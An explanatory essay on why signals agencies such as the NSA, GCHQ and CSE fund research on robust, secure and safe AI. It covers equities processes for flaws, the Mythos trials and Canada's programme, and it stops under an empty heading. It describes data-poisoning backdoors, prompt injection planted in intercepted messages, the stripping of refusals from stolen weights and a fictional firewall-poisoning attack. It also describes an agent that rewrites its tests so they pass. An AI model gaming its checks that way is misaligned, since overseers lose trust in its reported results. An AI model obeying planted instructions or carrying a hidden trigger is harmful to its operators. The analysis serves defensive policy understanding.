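# Why signals intelligence agencies fund research on robust, secure and safe AI

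## Signals agencies, and what they mean by robust, secure and safe

Signals intelligence is information a state gathers by intercepting communications and other electronic emissions, such as phone calls, e-mail, radio traffic and radar pulses. Signals agencies collect it from foreign targets. The best known include the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in Britain and the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) in Canada. Each also works to stop foreign services from doing the same to its own government. In the past few years, this protective work has spread to artificial intelligence (AI). The agencies now fund research on how AI systems fail and help test the most capable models.

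Canada's research programme concerns "robust, secure, and safe" AI. A system can have two of these qualities and lack the third, and funders choose research according to the kind of failure they have in mind. Much of what the agencies do with AI is secret, but their mandates and definitions are public, in statutes, funding calls and agency web pages. These documents are solid evidence of what an agency is allowed to do and what it says it wants, but much weaker evidence of what it does.

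### Two jobs under one roof

Canadian law sets out the arrangement most plainly. The Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) makes CSE both the national signals intelligence agency and the technical authority for cybersecurity and "information assurance", an older term for keeping information confidential, intact and available. To gather foreign intelligence, CSE may acquire information, "covertly or otherwise", from the global information infrastructure, which includes networks, the equipment on them, the emissions from that equipment and the data that all of these carry. Foreign intelligence means information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign people, states, organisations or terrorist groups. CSE also provides advice, guidance and services to protect the systems of federal institutions and any others that the responsible minister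 designates as important. It may acquire information from the same global infrastructure for this protective work.

Besides those two jobs, the Act lists three others: defensive cyber operations, active cyber operations (which may disrupt or interfere with what foreign targets can do), and technical help for police, security agencies and the armed forces.

British law gives GCHQ the same two functions. It may monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them, and it advises the government and the armed forces on cryptography and the protection of information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, is the public face of its protective work. The NSA describes its field as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, and counts both signals intelligence and cybersecurity as parts of it. Its protective work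 includes producing the codes that secure American weapons systems. In 2004 the NSA explained why it does both, saying that intelligence gives the country an information advantage over its adversaries and information assurance keeps anyone else from gaining one over it.

The traditional argument for combining codebreaking and code-making in a single agency is that people who break codes know best which ones will hold. CSE made a modern version of this argument in its *Transition binder for the Honourable David McGuinty, Minister of National Defence* (2025), calling the combination "secret sauce". It said that intelligence and threat reporting inform its cyber operations, the operations inform the reporting, and the government's advice to Canadians and industry improves as a result. CSE was arguing for its own powers, so its claims should be discounted accordingly.

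France and Germany keep cyber defence and interception in separate agencies. In France the cyber-defence body, ANSSI, answers to the prime minister through the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, intercepts communications under the armed forces ministry. In Germany the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) comes under the interior ministry, while the foreign intelligence service (BND), which intercepts communications, comes under the Chancellery. The two German bodies exchange information, and the BSI grew out of the BND's old cipher office, but they have separate chains of command. A French or German university that takes money from the cyber-defence body to study AI is therefore funded by an organisation with no interception mission, whereas in Canada the same kind of grant comes from an agency with both missions.

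The boundary moves even inside one agency. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that about a decade ago the NSA tried to merge its offensive and defensive organisations under a plan called NSA21, which many current and former officials regard as a failure. His article, which relies on unnamed sources, describes a new plan to replace the agency's directorates with five centres, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, told staff about the plan in early September 2026, which started a 30-day period for putting it into effect. If the account is right, AI and cybersecurity will have different chiefs. Nobody has said publicly what will happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the NSA's work on AI security.

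### How a model gets its behaviour

Programmers do not write the rules of a machine-learning model by hand. They collect examples, the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's answers come close to the ones in the examples. In its simplest form the procedure looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average error over $n$ examples as small as possible:

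$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, such as a sentence in Arabic, and $y_i$ is the answer the trainers want, here its English translation. $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ scores how far the model's answer is from the wanted one. A model's behaviour comes from the examples and the score, so anybody who can alter either can alter the behaviour. The trained weights, $\hat{\theta}$, are a file of numbers that anybody with access can copy.

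Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A foundation model is one that its developer has trained on very broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Its flaws may carry over into each adaptation. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

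### One principle, three adjectives

In 2023 CSE and the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), a federal funder of university science, invited proposals for unclassified research with a classified part attached. According to NSERC's call, the phrase "robust, secure, and safe" comes from Principle 1.4 of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

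Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, from planning and data collection to retirement. The aim is for them to "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. The principle applies this single test to all three qualities together and does not define them separately.

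The OECD has also changed the wording since CSE borrowed it. The call quotes the 2019 text, which says that AI systems should not pose unreasonable "safety risk". In May 2024 the OECD changed this to "safety and/or security risks". On a close reading, security had been a quality that a system needs in order to avoid harm, whereas a breach of security now counts as a harm in itself. The OECD also added that there should be ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". It moved traceability and risk management, which the call quotes as part of Principle 1.4, to the principle on accountability.

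In technical usage, a system is robust if it keeps working as intended when its data or conditions differ from those it was built for. It is secure if it resists deliberate attempts to corrupt, misdirect or copy it, or to extract information from it. It is safe if it poses no unreasonable risk of harm, whether or not anyone attacks it.

CSE focuses more on robustness and security than on safety. The call describes a "people-centric" approach as important but focuses instead on the mathematics of data and models. Its examples of research on models are ways to handle unfamiliar data, detect anomalies and estimate uncertainty, which NSERC lists as approaches to "robustness and security". It gives no example specific to safety, although the word is in the title.

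### Four failures

Suppose a translation model has learned the standard form of a language and then meets speakers of a dialect that its training data left out. It produces fluent nonsense, even though nobody has tampered with anything. The average in the formula was taken over sentences that did not include the dialect, so training did nothing to correct mistakes on it. This is a failure of robustness. The remedy is better data, or a model that flags unfamiliar input instead of guessing. Whether it is also a failure of safety depends on the use. A tourist might get the wrong dish, but the harm could be much greater if an intelligence analyst reads a joke as a threat.

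An attacker might tamper with the training data of a classifier that sorts computer files into harmless and malicious. The attacker adds malicious files that all contain the same string of bytes and are all labelled "harmless". The model with the lowest average error is now one that classifies any file containing the string as harmless. This model is robust by any everyday measure, since it copes with the usual variation in files and does well on ordinary tests, where files do not contain the string. But it is not secure, because the attacker can get any malicious file past it by adding the string. Hidden behaviour activated by a trigger is called a backdoor, and planting one through the training data is called data poisoning. An attacker who can edit the weights directly could get the same result without touching the data.

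In the third case, a thief copies the weights of a model that works perfectly. This is purely a security failure. The theft doesn't change the model's answers, so even a thorough performance test won't detect it. But the thief can then run the model without the owner's monitoring, fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and search at leisure for inputs that fool it, which will also fool the owner's copy. If the model has dangerous abilities, the theft can endanger people outside the company.

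In the last case, engineers ask an agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. There is no attacker, and the conditions are ordinary. Saying that the agent pursues an unintended goal means only that its behaviour reliably leads to an outcome its makers did not want; it need not imply anything about a mind. The problem often lies in the formula's $\ell$, because the score measured something close to what the trainers wanted and the model learned to satisfy the score. (Agents usually learn partly from rewards, not only from model answers, but the same point applies.) At other times the score is fine, but the training examples fit two different goals. Neither better protection for the weights nor a wider range of dialects would help. This is a failure of safety, and the most relevant part of the OECD's Principle 1.4 is its clause on overriding and repairing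 systems.

The cases differ in their cause, but an operator usually sees only the symptom. A bad translation looks the same whether the dialect was missing from the training data or somebody poisoned the data. This is one good reason to study the notions together, since a method that spots odd items in a training set may catch both careless errors and planted ones.

Some failures involve both robustness and security. An attacker may alter an input slightly, by changing a few pixels or words, so that a model gets it wrong. This is a matter of robustness because the altered input differs from those the model was trained on, and a matter of security because somebody caused the failure deliberately. Researchers call resistance to such attacks "adversarial robustness". An engineer may reasonably accept a model that errs at random on one input in a million, but an attacker who can search for that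 input can send it every time and make the model fail every time.

Misuse is harder to classify, because a language model that gives a criminal correct instructions for breaking into a network has neither malfunctioned nor been attacked. The OECD's scheme treats this as a safety problem, since Principle 1.4 covers "foreseeable use or misuse". People in signals agencies tend to call it a security problem, because the harm falls on the networks they protect. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who doesn't notice the difference will think that two documents agree when they don't.

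### The NSA's definition

The NSA defines AI security more briefly. The web page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes it as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre began in 2023 as the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that existing law covers, so the centre's subject is still AI in the ordinary sense.

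After the three verbs, the NSA adds that this security is a set of practices to protect training data, models, abilities and lifecycles from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". This addition is mostly about intruders, whereas the statement with the three verbs includes any wrong behaviour, whatever its cause.

A longer account, by Tahira Mammen, Bradford Kline and Benjamin Wall, opens The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal. (The journal carries a notice that its authors' views are not necessarily the agency's.) It takes the wide reading:

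- "Doing" the wrong thing covers everything that goes wrong while a model is in use. Prompt injection is the main deliberate example: an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. But the category also includes hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact), a first encounter with unfamiliar data, blind trust on the part of operators, and autonomous action with no human in the loop.
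- "Learning" the wrong thing covers poisoned data, and equally a data fault that nobody noticed or a well-meaning user whose feedback is wrong. Systems that keep learning from the data they process are especially exposed.
- "Revealing" the wrong thing ranges from leaking the design of a model to reconstructing a training image through repeated queries. An attacker who merely finds out whether a certain document was in the training data has already learned something.
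- A further category, with no verb of its own, covers the integrity of the model file over its life: insiders who alter it, malware hidden inside it, missing digital signatures, and backdoors.

The dialect fits under "doing", as an accident. The planted trigger could fit under "learning", but The Next Wave puts backdoors in the category without a verb, which makes some sense because poisoning is only one way to plant them. The stolen weights don't fit any of the three verbs well, since the model doesn't learn, do or reveal anything wrong when a thief copies a file. They are covered only by the word "thefts" in the NSA's second sentence. The agent that rewrites its tests fits the definition only on the wide reading, so the definition doesn't firmly settle whether the NSA regards misbehaviour without an attacker as its business.

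A larger difference from the OECD is that the NSA's definition is about protecting AI systems, while the OECD's is about protecting people from what AI systems might do. "Wrong", in the NSA's sense, most naturally means wrong according to the system's rightful owner, so a model that harms somebody else by doing exactly what its owner wants has done nothing wrong. The article in The Next Wave softens this somewhat by stating that owners of national security systems must make sure their models safeguard privacy and civil liberties. However, it treats this as the owner's duty, and the three verbs do not include it.

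### Three activities called AI security

Official texts use "AI security" for three kinds of work: protecting AI systems from attack and failure, protecting everything else from attackers who use AI, and using AI for defence, for instance to find and patch software flaws before anyone exploits them.

The NSA's centre had the first two in its brief from the start. The Next Wave describes it as looking for vulnerabilities "to and from AI". The centre's working list has six categories of threat, four concerning American AI systems and two concerning adversaries' use of their own AI. One of those two is hacking with greater speed, scale and sophistication. The worry is more that AI will make a great many beginners good enough than that it will make a single beginner better than an expert. The other is fabricated text, images, audio and video, which have already led employees to transfer large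 sums of money. The article also describes using AI for defence as part of the centre's own method, because a model that can help an intruder find a weak point can help the owner find it first.

These three activities need different research, and success in one can make another harder. A company that hardens its model against tampering and theft protects the model, but any criminals among its customers also get a sturdier tool. A model that gets better at finding software flaws helps defenders, but it also helps attackers if it leaks. A budget line or press release about "AI security" is therefore not very informative unless it is clear which of the three activities the money funds. The words "robust" and "secure" apply mainly to protecting AI systems. "Safe" covers attackers' use of AI, as a form of foreseeable misuse. None of the three words covers the use of AI for defence, at least until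 the defensive tool becomes a target.

Mammen, Kline and Wall's article includes a short story set in 2027, in which an AI-driven firewall guards the internet connection of an American military base and regularly retrains itself on the traffic it monitors. A foreign hacking group gets a copy, tests it in a laboratory and cannot get past it. The group then poisons the real firewall's training data by sending it harmless but slightly odd traffic. The firewall learns to treat this traffic as normal, and week by week what it accepts as normal moves closer to the attack the group has planned. The attackers do not use AI to attack, but the NSA's evaluators use it to automate part of their analysis. They confirm that the poisoning would work, find a way to identify and remove the poisoned items, and get the manufacturer to ship the fix in time.

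It is fiction, so it is evidence of how people at the NSA picture their role, not of real events. In it, a colleague on the signals intelligence side saves the base by calling one morning with overnight intercepts that identify the firewall and contain samples of the poisoned traffic. A purely defensive body would have had to hope that someone else passed the intercepts on.

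## Why a signals agency pays for this research

The agencies' case for funding AI research is spread across journal articles, calls for proposals and budget papers, and it has five premises. The agencies run AI on the data they collect. They must protect government systems that contain AI. Adversaries will attack those systems. Companies underfund the research that would help, because it brings no quick commercial return. Universities have skills that the agencies lack. The hardest step to defend is from these premises to the conclusion that a signals agency should pay, because somebody else could fund the research even if all five are true.

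### Using AI on intercepted data

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency had used AI in various forms for decades and now wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Two months earlier, the White House had directed intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

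The 2025 issue of The Next Wave has more concrete examples. Four research institutions built a prototype for intelligence analysts that searches a store of documents and has a language model summarize the results. At a summer workshop, more than 40 people worked on automating a "daily report" for each analyst. Another team built a detector for machine-written text, since an analyst may need to know whether a person wrote a message. These are prototypes, so they are better evidence of what the agency wants than of how much AI it uses.

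A signals agency intercepts messages written by its targets, so it can't trust the text it gives an AI model in the way that a company summarising its own files mostly can. A target who suspects that a machine reads his messages can plant instructions for it in them. The model's vendor can't easily test for this, since it never sees the intercepts. This is the best reason to think that using AI creates a need for research, though it is an inference from the nature of the work and not something Kosiba said.

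A summary saves time only if nobody has to reread everything behind it, which limits how far the agency could rely on buying a well-tested product and having people check the output. Kosiba said that a human would always "double-, triple-check", but he was talking about compliance with surveillance law, not accuracy.

Dependence on vendors gives the agency another motive to fund this research. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, during the company's dispute with the administration over export controls. An agency in that position has good reason to keep some expertise of its own, although this is at least as strong a reason to hire in-house staff as to fund university grants.

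### Systems to protect, and the people who would attack them

The duty to protect government systems is the best documented of the premises because it is set out in statute. The NSA also sets cybersecurity standards for national security systems and advises the companies that supply the armed forces. Both now use AI, and they adopt it quickly. A Pentagon official said that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A test can be run in four days only if it already exists, so any research has to be done beforehand.

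A lot of protection needs no new science. An operator can restrict a model's access, log what it does and keep it away from anything dangerous without understanding its weights. These measures limit the damage when a model fails, but they don't show whether somebody has planted a trigger in it, which is what the operator of an intrusion-detection model most needs to know.

There is less public evidence that adversaries will attack government AI. The poisoned firewall in The Next Wave is fictional. The New York Times cites two real Chinese campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids. These campaigns are good evidence of intent and skill, but they broke into networks and did not attack AI models. An attacker who can steal a password has little reason to spend months poisoning a training set. In *Securing AI*, a Georgetown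 University policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) thought it too early to know whether flaws in machine learning would do as much harm as flaws in ordinary software.

Government uses far more AI now than in 2022, which makes it a more attractive target. The agencies may also have classified evidence of attacks, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they can't see. The case for funding this research is stronger as a precaution, because research takes years and a government that waits for its first poisoned model will start too late.

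### What companies leave undone

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claims in *AI Forge*, its guide for university applicants, that private industry neglects national security problems with no "immediate commercial payoff". DARPA is inviting proposals, so it has an interest in calling the field neglected.

The claim is false if taken broadly. According to the NSA's journal, developers clean their training data and add "guardrails", measures that stop a finished model from producing unsafe output. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports for CNN that some companies have delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that partners could first repair software the models might attack. The laboratories also spend money to prevent their models from leaking customers' data, because leaks are bad for business.

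Companies have little reason to fund some of this research. They pay for protections that customers will buy, or whose absence would embarrass them. Few customers need an agent that can work across several classification levels without carrying secrets between them, which is one of the problems on DARPA's list. Other work has no obvious buyer because its benefits are widely shared. For example, a general method for detecting backdoors would help every developer, so the company that paid for it would get only a small part of the benefit.

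That is the usual argument for public funding, and nothing in it is specific to signals agencies. Civilian researchers make it too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and Dempsey recommend that public funding for AI research put more weight on security, and that governments provide test beds or enable audits.

### Skills and recruits

Canada's federal budget of April 2022 gave CSE C$17.7 million over five years, and C$5.5 million a year after that, for academics to split their time between publishable work and classified research at the agency. The stated purpose was to help the country's intelligence community stay "one step ahead of our adversaries". According to *Wanted* (Reevely, 2022), the Tutte Institute, CSE's in-house centre for theoretical research, had 12 full-time researchers, while the mathematics departments of Ottawa's two main universities had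 39 and 42 professors.

The comparison overstates the gap a little, since CSE also has applied researchers and a centre that looks for security flaws in hardware and software. But Megan Dewar, the institute's head, said that if she hires one person in a field that is new to the institute, that person is "on an island". A grant to a university gives the agency access to an existing group.

Recruitment is another motive, though in Canada it has to be inferred because the budget did not mention it. Christopher Parsons, then at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told Reevely that the NSA keeps close ties with universities in order "to pursue talent", and that Britain does much the same. The terms of the Canadian funding also suggest this motive, since an academic who already has a security clearance, knows the building and has worked on the agency's problems is much easier to hire than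 a stranger. CSE's later call for proposals, which had a classified part, is also consistent with it. The Americans come closer to stating the motive in The Next Wave, which lists a "pipeline of burgeoning talent" among the things universities provide.

An agency could instead read what universities publish, which costs almost nothing, but it would have no say in the research questions and nobody to consult about its secret problems. The classified part of a grant is supposed to provide both, but that work may not always go ahead. Andrea Charron of the University of Manitoba warned that vetting an academic could take longer than the funding for the position lasts.

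### Why not a civilian funder?

If the research is a public good and the skills are in universities, a government could fund it through its science council. The results would be open, researchers would not have to wonder whether they were helping a surveillance agency, and nobody would need a security clearance.

Civilian bodies already take part in these programmes, so the choice is not simply between a civilian funder and an intelligence agency. NSERC ran the Canadian competition with CSE. DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), a civilian body that tests advanced models. The best argument for involving an intelligence agency is that intelligence on foreign threats improves the advice defenders get, which is also CSE's argument for combining its two jobs. A science council doesn't have that intelligence and couldn't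 share it with most professors if it did.

This is a good argument for the classified work but a much weaker one for the open work, where the agency supplies money and a choice of topics. A science council could supply both if it had a few agency experts on its selection panel. The open grants make more sense as a way to build relationships that lead to the classified work, and CSE's design is consistent with that.

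### Repair it or use it

A signals agency also has a conflict of interest that a science council doesn't. When it learns how a system fails, it can help the owner fix the system or keep quiet and use the failure against someone else. Parsons thought a university couldn't realistically avoid this conflict by accepting money only for defensive problems, because someone who studies how an enemy might aim a missile at Canada is also studying how Canada might fire one back.

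In AI, defensive and offensive work overlap very directly. Anyone who can reliably find a backdoor in a Canadian department's model has learned a lot about hiding one in a foreign ministry's model. Publishing the research helps to some extent, because the foreign ministry can read it too. But papers describe methods, while only whoever finds a particular model's failure on a particular input knows about it, and an agency with that knowledge has to decide what to do.

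Governments have long faced the same decision about ordinary software. They call the competing interests in a flaw "equities", and the United States, Britain and Canada have each published a procedure for weighing them.

The American procedure is in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw, and it works as follows:

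1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It notifies a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. An agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
3. If one objects, experts from the agencies concerned try to settle the matter among themselves.
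4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it has to. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the police and the military, and also from civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce.
5. An agency that loses can take the dispute up to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to inform the vendor within seven business days. If it is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

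In Britain, GCHQ runs the process. GCHQ (2018) says it does not disclose every flaw it finds. A panel of technical experts from across the intelligence community, including the NCSC, examines each flaw. The GCHQ Equity Board then makes the decision, with representatives from other departments when needed, according to Tech Monitor. A committee under the NCSC's chief executive oversees the board. The 2019 annual report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the agencies' use of intrusive powers, describes disclosure as the starting position. To keep a flaw secret, GCHQ must find a "clear and overriding" national security benefit, according to *The Equities Process*, a page from the commissioner's office (IPCO). GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

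The commissioner's inspectors visited twice in 2019 and saw evidence that GCHQ made careful decisions about individual flaws. They questioned how far it was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it was keeping secret. This matters because each flaw can seem worth keeping secret while the whole collection leaves the country badly exposed. The commissioner's oversight was voluntary at first and has had a legal basis since December 2022.

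Canada's version, CSE's *Equities Management Framework*, is the most detailed about who does what. A technical panel from the cyber defence, signals intelligence and research branches assesses a flaw and makes a recommendation. A review board, co-chaired by the cyber defence and signals intelligence branches, has to reach consensus. If it can't, the question goes to the heads of those branches, and then to the Chief of CSE. The police and the domestic security service have seats on the board, but no civilian department does. CSE reviews each retained flaw at least every twelve months.

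The factors include how widely Canadians use the product, which adversaries could exploit the flaw, how valuable it is to CSE and whether another tool would do the same job. CSE may also build a defence for government systems and critical infrastructure while keeping the flaw secret, which leaves every other user of the product exposed.

All three procedures keep the decision inside government, and in Britain and Canada it rests largely with bodies that want to use the flaws. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, made this complaint about Britain in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, thought separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make matters worse. He argued that the rest of the intelligence community would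 go on looking for flaws, while the defenders would see fewer of them and have less say. He may well be right about the NCSC, but his argument only supports giving defenders a seat on the board, not excluding everyone else.

The American and British equities processes each exempt flaws that the other country has shared, according to SecurityWeek, so those flaws can stay secret without a new decision. The NCSC also exempts anything outsiders report to it and promises to disclose it, according to Townsend, also in SecurityWeek. Without that promise, few researchers would report anything to the NCSC, because it is part of GCHQ.

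### Flaws that nobody can patch

The three procedures apply to flaws in information systems or technology, but their definitions do not clearly cover every flaw in an AI model. CSE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that lets "an unauthorized user" access a system in a way that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Prompt injection that makes an agent hand over private files fits this quite well. A photograph that an attacker has altered to fool an image classifier does not obviously fit, because the attacker never gains access to anything. A customer who talks a model out of its refusals does not obviously fit either, because the customer is an authorised user. A translation model that fails on a dialect is clearly outside the definition.

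The American charter has a similar problem. It excludes misuse of a product's ordinary features and the discovery that a product has no built-in security. An agency lawyer could describe many weaknesses of language models in one of those two ways. Both the American and Canadian processes also exclude flaws that are already public, which rules out well-known types of attack. It is less clear whether they cover an unpublished trigger that works on a particular model when the type of attack is public.

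If a flaw falls outside the definition, nobody has to weigh disclosure at all. The agency can simply keep it.

Even if the process does apply, it depends on disclosure leading to a repair. For ordinary software it often does, because the vendor can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and send out a patch. A model has no faulty lines to rewrite, so the usual repair is to add the bad input to the training examples with the right answer, then minimise the average error again. This changes the answer to that input and to others like it. But each weight affects many answers, so the repair can spoil some that were right, and it doesn't guarantee a right answer to the next input an attacker tries. If the developer has published the weights, it also can't recall the copies.

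Lohn and Hoffman call machine-learning flaws "often fundamentally different" from software flaws and argue that disclosure practices have to adapt. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate reporting system that would also cover harmful behaviour no attacker caused. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, prefer to extend existing cybersecurity policies to AI. All three mainly address how an honest finder should tell a developer about a flaw, whereas an intelligence agency also has to decide whether to tell anyone.

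The agency has more reason to keep a flaw secret when the developer can't fully fix it. Disclosure then does less good, and it does more harm because attackers learn about the flaw while it still works. Under Canada's framework, CSE may postpone disclosure when releasing the flaw would raise the risk to Canadians, until somebody reduces that risk. If nobody can, CSE may postpone disclosure indefinitely.

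Secrecy also has drawbacks. People who know that a model is unreliable can stop using it for important decisions or have a person check its output, even if there is no patch. And if a Canadian department and a foreign ministry have built their systems on the same published model, a weakness that CSE keeps secret for use abroad also leaves the Canadian department exposed.

### The Mythos trials

The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos shows the conflict in practice. Anthropic announced the model in the spring of 2026 but withheld it from public release because it is so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The Pentagon had recently banned the company as a "supply chain risk", after Anthropic refused to supply it without assurances against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the NSA got an exception.

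Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well the model can identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Times article, as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, is slightly stronger. It describes tests to gauge the model's "potential to hack into highly protected foreign networks", and elsewhere describes the NSA as "seeking out potential weaknesses" in those networks. Evaluating the model is different from looking for a way into a network, although a successful test against a real network would do both.

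All of this comes from unnamed current and former officials. Kosiba would not say which models the NSA uses. The Financial Times had gone further in June, reporting that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It was unclear whether those engineers had any part in live operations.

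The defensive half has somewhat better support. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official's claim is more careful, since finding flaws within hours does not mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

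Whether the two uses conflict depends on where the flaw is. If Mythos finds a badly configured server on an American base, the NSA will want it fixed, but nobody expects the NSA to tell an Iranian ministry about one, and the American charter doesn't cover poor configuration anyway. The difficult case is a flaw in software that both sides run. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the NSA has used Mythos to search for such flaws in Microsoft's products. These are ordinary software vulnerabilities, so the equities process should apply in full. What the NSA did with any that it found is unknown.

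Models like Mythos also strain the process, which gives each agency five business days per flaw to object and was not designed for thousands of flaws. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI now finds exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale, and that this increases the tension between offensive and defensive interests.

AI also makes it less likely that a flaw an agency withholds from the vendor will stay secret. Such a flaw is useful only until others find it. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in June that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, a rival intelligence service with a comparable model will find many of the same flaws, which strengthens the case for telling the vendor quickly.

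But whoever has the best model first still gets a head start, and the flaws it finds are briefly worth more than ever. The presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to volunteer up to 30 days' early access to models designated by the NSA's director. It leaves the conditions of use to a later framework and does not itself forbid the government from looking for flaws to exploit. One recently departed senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". This argument about offence suggests that the NSA's interest in such models goes well beyond repairing its own networks.

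### The clearinghouse

The same order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American infrastructure. The clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, is meant to stop organisations from scanning for the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

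It deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Its task does not include poisoned models or altered inputs, so it does nothing to fill the gap in the disclosure procedures.

The White House launched it on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. An official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would sort and fix the flaws together, but declined to name the companies. The early emphasis seemed to be on banks, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. It also warned that the main legal protections for companies that share information about such flaws would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them.

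In August, CISA and the Treasury opened the part of Gold Eagle that takes in vulnerability reports. It checks the reports and removes duplicates, and those that qualify become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate disclosure with vendors (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). So far, Gold Eagle is mainly a better way of taking in reports for an existing service. That could be useful, since CISA says AI is producing more reports than VINCE can handle alone. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected it to help somewhat in deciding what to patch first.

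The NSA's role is unclear. The order names its director, while later descriptions, such as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, list only its parent department alongside the Treasury and CISA. Reports are sent on to VINCE, which suggests that disclosure is the normal outcome. But the order does not promise, as the NCSC does, that reported flaws will stay out of the equities process, nor does it prevent the NSA from seeing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. A company deciding whether to report a flaw therefore has reason to ask what the NSA could do with it.

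CISA's position has also become less certain. It had no visible role in the separate AI security task force that the White House set up in the autumn, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, from early October. CISA was still missing a month later, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, and experts warned that without it the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

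## Canada's programme: open university research with a classified part

The Canadian government first planned to fund individual professors. Its 2022 budget promised a "unique research chair program", according to University Affairs' *Federal budget prioritizes innovation, but the postsecondary sector’s role is unclear*. When CSE and NSERC set up their partnership in August 2023, they offered grants to groups instead. Group grants suit a programme that depends on security clearances, because a group can send whichever members pass the vetting, while an arrangement with a lone professor ends if that professor fails.

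CSE and NSERC fund what they call Research Communities, groups of professors from several Canadian universities, with their students and staff, who share one grant. The two funders planned four calls for proposals between 2023 and 2028, each on a different topic, starting with robust, secure and safe AI. The programme's web page lists making academics aware of "research problems of interest to CSE" as the first purpose and creating new knowledge as the second.

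### Who pays and who chooses

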